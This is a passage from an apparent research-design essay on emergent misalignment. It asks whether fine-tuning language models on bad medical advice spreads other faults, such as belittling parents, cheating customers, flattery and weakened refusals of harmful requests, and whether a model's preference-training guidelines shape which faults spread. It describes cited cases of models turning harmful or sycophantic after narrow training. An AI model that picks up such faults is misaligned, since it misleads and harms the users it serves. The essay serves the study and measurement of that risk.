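$$D=(s_A-s_B)(c_{ia}-c_{ib})+2e.$$

Suppose copy A is one and a half times as susceptible as copy B, and bad medical advice is more closely linked to belittling parents ($c_{ia}=10$ points) than to cheating customers ($c_{ib}=4$ points). Then $D$ is 3 points even if guidelines have no effect on the links. Choosing faults $a$ and $b$ to which bad medical advice spreads about equally in the helpful-only copy makes this error small, which is one reason to include that copy.

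### Starting rates and forgotten rules

Copies that forbid a fault will start out committing it less often, which can badly distort $D$. In the toy network, training shifted the input to the logistic function, which is the log-odds, $\log(r/(1-r))$ for a rate $r$. Suppose bad medical advice raises the log-odds of every fault by 1 in both copies. A forbidden fault that starts at 2% then rises to 5.3%, while a permitted one that starts at 10% rises to 23.2%. $D$ is then about −20 points, even though training shifted the log-odds of every fault equally.

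Researchers should therefore also calculate $D$ in log-odds and be suspicious if the signs disagree. They agree in the table above, where $D$ in log-odds is about 3.1. Dividing by the remaining room, as Domingues and colleagues do, helps with faults that are already common but hardly changes figures as low as these.

A positive $D$ on both scales could still mean that the copies had forgotten their guidelines. Preference training may be shallow enough for any large change to the model to erase it, and bad medical advice probably changes a model more than sound advice does, because the model already gives sound advice. The matched benign training would then correct for too little of the forgetting. A stricter control would train the copies on something odd but harmless, such as correct medical answers in archaic English, until their weights have moved as far as they did in the harmful training.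 If "kettle" returns just as often after that, the fault in the medical advice did not cause its return.

Researchers should also compare the rate of each forbidden fault with its rate in a copy that never had the rule. In the invented table, belittling parents rises to 14% in the copy that forbids it. This is still below the 16% in the copy without the rule, so the rise shows only the loss of a prohibition. Mowshowitz's phrase suggests a stronger effect, in which a model writes the forbidden word more often than if nobody had forbidden it.

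### Judges, refusals and incoherent answers

A judge with one culture's morals could make the familiar cluster appear in every matrix. A more capable judge may be no fairer, because Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models differ in their moral concerns from one another and from a nationally representative sample of people, and that these differences grow as models become more capable. It helps to ask a narrower question than "Is this answer misaligned?", such as "Does this answer belittle the user's parents?", so that the judge has to recognise an act rather than decide whether it is wrong.

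A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, one judge gave nearly the same scores each time it rated the same answers, but its agreement with a second judge was only moderate, at 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People from each relevant culture should rate a sample of answers, especially where two judges disagree. A script or a simple rubric does most of the scoring for the moon, rounded numbers and forbidden words, so these columns of the matrix are the most trustworthy.

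A copy whose guidelines contain many prohibitions may refuse more questions, and a refused question can't produce a fault. Counting refusals as good conduct could therefore make the stricter copy look as though fewer faults had spread. Domingues and colleagues count refusals as good conduct when they measure dangerous or abusive content, but leave them out when they measure deception and sycophancy. Both choices are reasonable for a benchmark, but researchers comparing guidelines should report refusals separately and calculate $D$ with and without them.

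Better still, they can ask questions that give a model little reason to refuse. Rao and colleagues found no strong sign of misalignment on a standard set of harmful requests, and concluded that the misalignment mainly involves harmful answers to innocent questions. For example, a model asked "My mother keeps ringing me at work, what should I do?" could belittle the mother even though the question doesn't ask it to.

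Harmful training can also make a model incoherent. In Domingues and colleagues' benchmark, the share of coherent answers from Qwen3 8B fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points. Discarding incoherent answers may bias the sample, because the worst answers could also be the most garbled. Researchers should compare checkpoints with similar coherence and vary the cut-offs. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeated its main test with misalignment cut-offs from 50 to 90, and found that the rates changed but the pattern before and after fine-tuning did not. Conclusions drawn from $D$ should also hold across different cut-offs.

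### Overlap in wording

The answers that belittle parents might happen to discuss illness, while those about cheating customers discuss car repairs. Copy A, which learns to reject the parent answers, may then associate illness with rejection. Training it on bad medical advice would weaken that association, so it would belittle parents more often for reasons unrelated to morality. Training the copies on the same texts doesn't solve this, because only copy A consistently rejects the parent answers.

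To fix this, researchers should draw the prompts for every rule from the same mixture of topics. Half the answers that belittle a parent might come from conversations about health and half from conversations about money, with the same split for the cheating and moon answers. Researchers should also exclude any example that belongs to two categories, as Orgad and colleagues did in their tests across kinds of harm. Then, before the harmful training, they can use the distance measure from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* to check how far the medical training data is from the test questions for each fault in every copy. If the distances differ between copies in the same direction as $D$, the result is doubtful.

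One model should write the answers for all the guidelines, so that differences in style aren't mistaken for differences in morals. Del Pinal and colleagues used a lightly safety-trained model for this. A heavily trained one might soften every answer that cheats a customer but write about the moon as asked, which would make some rules clearer than others.

### Number of runs

Two training runs with the same data can produce different models, so thousands of answers from one model are still evidence about only one run. Jose and Stastny handled this well by reducing each run to a single score and comparing five runs without the documents to four runs with them. The scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents and from 0.37 to 0.55 with them. Nine runs can be divided into groups of five and four in 126 ways, and the actual division gave the largest difference, so the $p$-value was 1/126,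 or 0.008, the smallest possible with this number of runs.

The same test works for $D$. Each run under guidelines $A$ or $B$ gives one value of $T(g,i,a)-T(g,i,b)$, and the test shuffles the labels $A$ and $B$ among the runs. With three runs per group, which is common in this literature, the smallest possible two-sided $p$-value is 0.1, so the result would be inconclusive even if the two groups' values didn't overlap at all.

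If these values vary between runs with a standard deviation of $s$, the number of runs needed for each set of guidelines is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{16\,s^2}{D^2},$$

for an 80% chance of detecting $D$ at the usual 5% level. The spread of Jose and Stastny's scores suggests a standard deviation of 5 to 9 points for a single condition. With $s$ at 8 points, a $D$ of 12 points needs about seven runs per set and a $D$ of 6 needs about 28. Eight would be a sensible minimum, and a pilot should measure $s$ first.

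Each run has to include its own preference training. If researchers train one copy on each set of guidelines and then fine-tune it eight times, they learn how much the fine-tuning varies, but not whether a second copy trained on the same guidelines would behave differently. They should also name $i$, $a$ and $b$ before seeing any results, because a matrix with six columns has 15 pairs of faults, and the largest of 15 differences will often look large by chance.

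Haseeb and Tahir's test is a reasonable size for each run, with 168 questions from outside the training field and eight answers to each. It is better to ask many questions a few times each than a few questions hundreds of times, because answers to the same question tend to be similar.

### Size and cost

The model size needed depends mainly on the choice of faults. Training on insecure code rarely misaligns models small enough to post-train dozens of times, but Haseeb and Tahir's 3-billion-parameter Qwen models gave misaligned answers to 26.8% of questions after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters should be large enough if the faults are bad advice and bad manners in ordinary prose.

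A null result at that size would leave some doubt. Janus, a pseudonymous commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, expected weaker models to make shallower connections. Repeating the scrambled comparison on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 would reduce that doubt, even with only five runs per version.

The whole design uses eight sets of guidelines, with eight runs of preference training on each, for 64 runs in total. Each of the 64 resulting models is then given 12 short fine-tunings, one for each of six faults and one for each fault's benign match, which makes 768. Dutulescu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on about 209,000 preference pairs. Roughly assuming that a run of that size takes 40 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor), 64 runs would take about 2,560. With 20,000 pairs each, they would take about a tenth of that. The smaller dataset is enough for a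 first attempt, but a defender of the post-training view could fairly object that real assistants receive far more training, so the main comparison should be repeated once with the full dataset.

Most of the design's value comes from the two scrambled versions, with bad medical advice as the only trained fault. This small part of the design needs 16 rounds of preference training and 32 fine-tunings.

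### A cheaper version

Researchers who can't run preference training themselves can use models that others have trained in stages. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public checkpoints from before and after preference training for Olmo 2 at four sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, Tülu 3 and Zephyr. It also lists the base models for the Olmo families. Researchers could train the same few faults into each checkpoint and compare the matrices from one stage to the next.

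Since base models answer questions poorly, the test could use the 240 unfinished sentences from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, which models can complete at every stage of training. One begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, and after training on insecure code, it wrote that it would fetch a gun.

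This version can show whether preference training changes the pattern of spread. It can't show that moral guidelines are responsible, because each stage also changes style, length and general ability, and the ideas of good conduct behind all these families are fairly similar. The eleven characters of Maiya and colleagues vary more, and the trained models are public for Qwen, Llama and Gemma. But those models were trained from finished assistants, and most of the characters are familiar from novels.

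The forbidden-word test is the best option on a modest budget. Researchers could start from the public Olmo 3 checkpoint that has had instruction training but no DPO, and take a few thousand pairs from its open preference data. They would edit the rejected answers to contain "kettle" in half the runs and "ladder" in the other half, and make the word that isn't forbidden appear equally often in preferred and rejected answers. The checkpoint has already learned some ordinary morals, but that doesn't matter here because they don't include a rule against either word. After eight runs for each word, followed by training on bad and sound medical advice, researchers could compute $D$ without a judge.

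## How to read the possible results

The views disagree most about guidelines that no human culture follows. The table shows what each view predicts will happen after researchers train every copy to give bad medical advice.

| Guidelines | Shaping claim | Pretraining view | No single cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar moral codes | Each copy commits more of the acts its own code forbids | Each copy acts like the wrongdoers that text associates with its code | Both copies misbehave most on questions that resemble the medical ones |
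| Scrambled, versions A and B | Each copy commits more of the acts its own list forbids, even innocent ones | Both copies commit the same familiar wrongs, whichever list forbids them | As above |
| Standard with a taboo word | The banned word returns along with the familiar cluster | The familiar cluster appears, but the word stays rare | The word returns, if at all, on questions that resemble the medical ones |
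| Helpful-only control | Links that depend on prohibitions are missing | The familiar cluster appears in full | The pattern is the same as in the other copies |

If the shaping claim is right, $D$ (the difference in differences from the last section) should be positive in every comparison. If the pretraining view is right, $D$ should be positive only for familiar codes. If there is no single cluster, $D$ should be near zero once the test questions for both faults are equally similar to the medical data.

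Mowshowitz's variant of the pretraining view, in which a model turns against norms in general, makes the same prediction as the shaping claim for scrambled guidelines. A positive $D$ with scrambled guidelines would therefore show that guidelines affect the pattern of misbehaviour, but not whether the model reversed a learned tendency or turned against norms in general.

### A worked example

Suppose the two scrambled versions give these results. All the numbers are invented.

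| Guidelines and measured fault | After sound medical advice | After bad medical advice | $T$, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, belittling parents (forbidden) | 2% | 20% | 18 |
| A, cheating customers (permitted) | 10% | 16% | 6 |
| B, belittling parents (permitted) | 10% | 17% | 7 |
| B, cheating customers (forbidden) | 2% | 19% | 17 |

Then $D=(18-6)-(7-17)=22$ points. To judge whether chance could produce this, assume that each of the four transfers varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, that each is an average over five runs, that the four are independent, and that the rates after sound advice are known exactly. The standard error is

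$$\text{SE}(D)=\sqrt{4\times\frac{5^2}{5}}\approx 4.5 ,$$

so $D$ is almost five standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval from about 13 to 31.

Each assumption affects that estimate. The cells are not independent, because researchers measure both faults in the same five models. If some runs make a model worse at everything, the errors partly cancel in the subtraction. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two faults, the standard error falls to 3.2, and with a correlation of −0.5 it rises to 5.5. The rates after sound advice also vary between runs. If they varied as much as the others, and independently, the standard error would be 6.3. It would probably be lower, since rates near 2% have little room to vary.

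The spread of 5 points matters most. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on harmless data, with three random seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. Compliance rates typically differed by 5 points across the three seeds, a standard deviation of about 3. But in one case they differed by 26 points, a standard deviation of at least 13. With a spread that large, the standard error of $D$ would be 11.6, and 22 points would no longer be convincing. These figures also leave out any variation from preference training, because every run for a given model started from the same finished assistant.

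### Forgetting a rule or reversing it

Even a reliable $D$ of 22 would not show that bad medical advice had reversed the rules. If the training had only erased them, belittling parents would rise in copy A to 17%, the rate in copy B, which never had that rule. Cheating would rise in copy B to 16%, the rate in copy A. The transfers would then be 15, 6, 7 and 14, and $D$ would be 16. Only the remaining 6 points would be evidence of reversal, and with a standard error of 4.5 they could easily be due to chance.

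If bad medical advice erases the rules, that still suggests a link between the medical rule and the others, unless any further training would erase them too. The stricter harmless control from the last section can check this. If the control also gives a $D$ of about 16, most of the effect is ordinary forgetting.

How much a benign fine-tune weakens refusals depends heavily on its data. Cao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. When asked how to rob a bank, the model then began its answer with planning the heist. It still refused after the same amount of training on school mathematics problems. Across seven chat models, training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, while training on the mathematics problems did so in only one model. A benign fine-tune on mathematics could therefore miss most of the forgetting.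 Open-ended requests on everyday subjects, with answers as long as the bad medical ones, would be a better check for it.

"Forgetting" may also be the wrong word. Cao and colleagues built simple classifiers that used each original model's internal activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the classifiers worked as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer, the separation between harmful and harmless requests had typically fallen to 38% of its original size in the versions that had become more compliant, compared with 87% in the rest. The models could still distinguish the requests but acted on the distinction less. Similarly, after Orgad and colleagues removed the weights for harmful answers, the models could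 still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks.

This kind of classifier probably can't distinguish a lapsed rule from a reversed one, because the model may still recognise the forbidden act in both cases. A forced choice between two answers is more useful. In Puri and Prakash's reward models, harmful answers originally scored 37.1 points lower on average than sound ones. They scored 3.0 points lower after harmless training in politeness, 2.6 points higher after harmful medical training, and 3.6 points higher after harmful financial training.

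The politeness control's preference for sound advice fell from 2.8 standard deviations to 1.3, measured against the variation between pairs. The raw gap nearly disappeared because training had also shrunk the whole scale of rewards. Harmless training therefore weakened the preference, while harmful training reversed it. To distinguish these outcomes for other rules, researchers could give each copy similar pairs in which one answer breaks a rule. A copy that has lost the rule should choose like a copy that never had it, while one that has reversed the rule should choose the forbidden answer more often.

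### When the guidelines seem to make no difference

A $D$ near zero would count against the shaping claim only if the copies had learned different guidelines. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that standard preference training may hardly change a model's values. They post-trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and tracked the models' stances on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. Instruction training largely set these stances. DPO on a standard dataset then changed the average probability of a supportive, neutral or opposed answer by at most 0.13 on abortion, immigration and climate change. They attribute this small change to the dataset, in which the preferred and rejected answers took similar positions and differed mainly in style.

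They then used 9,453 prompts with pairs of answers on opposite sides of an issue. DPO changed the models' stances substantially, but only part of the way when it favoured a stance that instruction training had made unlikely. The pairs for the guidelines experiment would contrast clearly, since only one answer breaks a rule. Some rules would still be harder to teach than others. A ban on rounding numbers, unlike a ban on belittling parents, works against a habit that instruction training probably encourages. If the scrambled copies obey their rules less reliably than the familiar ones, a smaller $D$ may only reflect weaker learning. Researchers could train the scrambled copies until they comply equally well, then repeat the comparison.

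The training in bad advice may also have failed. For their benchmark, Domingues and colleagues trained Qwen3.8 27B on made-up facts and on flattery, and almost no misbehaviour spread. On subjects missing from the training data, the trained faults themselves scored 0.000 and −0.001, compared with 0.974 and 0.224 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen had barely picked up the faults outside their original subjects, so the lack of other misbehaviour is weak evidence about how it links faults. In a guidelines experiment, researchers need to check whether the model gives bad advice on new medical questions before they interpret the other columns.

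Too much harmful training can also hide a difference. Domingues and colleagues found large differences between behaviours in models with low or moderate rates of misalignment on the usual eight questions. The five models with rates between 45% and 48% had very similar profiles, perhaps because their faults had little room left to increase. Two copies trained on different guidelines could converge in the same way, so researchers should also compare them at earlier checkpoints.

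### Positive results that fit more than one view

A positive $D$ for the two cultural codes fits both main views, because each copy may only be imitating a familiar kind of hypocrite. More runs would make the result more precise but wouldn't distinguish between the views. A positive $D$ for the cultural codes and a $D$ near zero for the scrambled lists would favour the pretraining view, provided the copies had learned both kinds of rules equally well.

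Similarity to the training data is harder to rule out, because preference training can change it. In the toy network, forbidding two faults together made their internal representations more alike. If copy A's questions about parents end up closer to the medical data than copy B's, similarity may predict the results perfectly even though the guidelines caused that similarity. Researchers can address this by measuring similarity both before and after preference training. Distances in the shared starting model can't depend on the guidelines. If they predict the spread equally well in both copies, that supports the view that there is no single cluster. If only the distances after preference training predict it, and the researchers have balanced topics and wording between the lists, the guidelines have probably changed the pattern by changing what the model represents as similar.

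Simple distance may also be too weak a rival explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tested whether it could predict how evil the answers became when a question was reworded or had random tokens added. In three models, the correlations ranged from −0.23 to +0.07. The paper then used its main set of prompts to fit the direction in the original model's activity that best predicted evil answers after fine-tuning. This direction predicted the effects of these changes with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75. A fair test should fit such a direction for each copy on unrelated prompts and check whether $D$ remains after subtracting its predictions.

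The benign control can be misleading too. Domingues and colleagues trained Ministral 3 14B on secure code, and its average score over the eight behaviours rose by 0.275, while no other control in the study exceeded 0.090. This control used different prompts from the insecure-code data, so training on code in general may have caused some of the change. If such a control raised the scores of only one copy, subtracting that rise would make misbehaviour appear to spread less in that copy. Researchers should therefore publish the rates measured before any fine-tuning as well as the differences.

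### Estimating how much comes from each stage

Pretraining may supply an initial pattern that guidelines then alter. To estimate the two contributions, researchers can train the same faults into a copy that has had instruction training but no preference training. Call its transfer matrix $T_0$. For a trained fault $i$ that all the guidelines forbid, they can then fit

$$T(g,i,j)=s_g+\alpha\,T_0(i,j)+e\,F(g,j),$$

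where $s_g$ is the general rise in misbehaviour under guidelines $g$, $\alpha$ is the fraction of the earlier pattern that survives preference training, $F(g,j)$ is 1 if $g$ forbids fault $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $e$ is the extra rise in forbidden faults.

Suppose that in the earlier copy bad medical advice raises belittling parents by 5 points and cheating customers by 4. The worked example then gives $e=11$, $\alpha=1$ and $s_g=2$ for both versions. The rise of 18 points in belittling parents under A is made up of:

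- 2 points of general deterioration, or 11% of the rise;
- 5 points from the link that existed before preference training, or 28%;
- 11 points from the prohibition, or 61%.

Even the 11 points could mostly be a lapsed rule, because complete erasure would account for 8 of them.

The fit is exact only because there are four numbers and four unknowns. It also estimates $\alpha$ very poorly, because the two earlier links differ by only one point, which gives $\alpha$ a standard error of about 2.2 even if $T_0$ is known exactly. Similar links are useful for calculating $D$, but estimating the shares requires a larger matrix in which some faults start out strongly linked to the trained one and others hardly linked at all. Scrambled guidelines also make the shares easier to separate. Familiar codes tend to forbid the acts that text already links, so either source could explain the same rise.

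This comparison counts instruction training as part of the inherited share. To separate it from pretraining, researchers would need another matrix from the base model, prompted with unfinished sentences instead of questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* gives a rough idea of what to expect. On its ten-point scale, training on insecure code made DeepSeek-V3.1-Base 1.3 points more misaligned than secure code did with one seed and 2.3 points with the other. The differences for the post-trained DeepSeek-V3.1 were 3.1 and 4.4 points, so the average effect in the base model was about half as large.

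These results don't establish that pretraining supplies half of the cluster. The smaller of the two base-model results was not statistically significant, and the post-trained model may have worsened more because it started out better behaved. An average over many kinds of misbehaviour also can't show whether the same kinds increased together in both models.

### What safety tests could miss

If clusters depend on guidelines, a safety test designed for one developer's model could miss the faults of another's. In the worked example, a test that covered cheating but not disrespect for parents would show a rise of 6 points for copy A and 17 for copy B. A would look almost three times as robust, even though its rate of belittling parents had risen by 18 points.

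Current benchmarks have gaps of this kind. None of the eight behaviours that Domingues and colleagues measure concerns disloyalty, disrespect for parents or the treatment of sacred things. The 240 sentences in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cover eight categories drawn from 13 earlier works on AI safety, ethics and risk, including deception, bias and self-preservation. Of these, "Authority and Obedience" is probably the closest to a duty-centred code. These choices suit the models the researchers tested, but they would detect little of the misbehaviour specific to a model whose guidelines put family duty first.

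A narrow test can mislead even within the familiar cluster. Domingues and colleagues ranked their harmful datasets by the usual eight questions and by average change over their eight behaviours, and the two rankings ordered 21% of the dataset pairs differently. Models trained to flatter scored slightly lower on the eight questions than models trained on bad financial advice, but their average change in behaviour was more than twice as large. Labels such as "sycophancy" can also cover separate faults. Harmful training raised political flattery by 0.248 on average but hardly changed how often models abandoned a correct answer when a user asked if they were sure.

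Developers would also have to be careful about using one fault as a warning of others. For example, a developer could use a quick check for increased rudeness to decide whether to investigate a customer's fine-tuned model further, but this works only if rudeness rises along with more serious faults. Developers would have to establish that for each set of guidelines. To choose warning signs, a developer could train spare copies of its model on several small faults before release and record which other faults appear.

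If the pretraining view is right, developers whose models learned from similar text could share much of this work. If there is no single cluster, the best test questions would depend on the customer's data. Del Pinal and colleagues point out that a media company may care mainly about misinformation and a biotechnology company about biological weapons. Each might test only for that problem, even if its fine-tuning data is closer to questions about something else. Measuring how close the data is to different kinds of questions before training would help testers decide what to test for.

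Tests should cover more than a model's own guidelines. Copy A's rules permit cheating customers, so a test based only on those rules would miss the 6-point rise in that behaviour.
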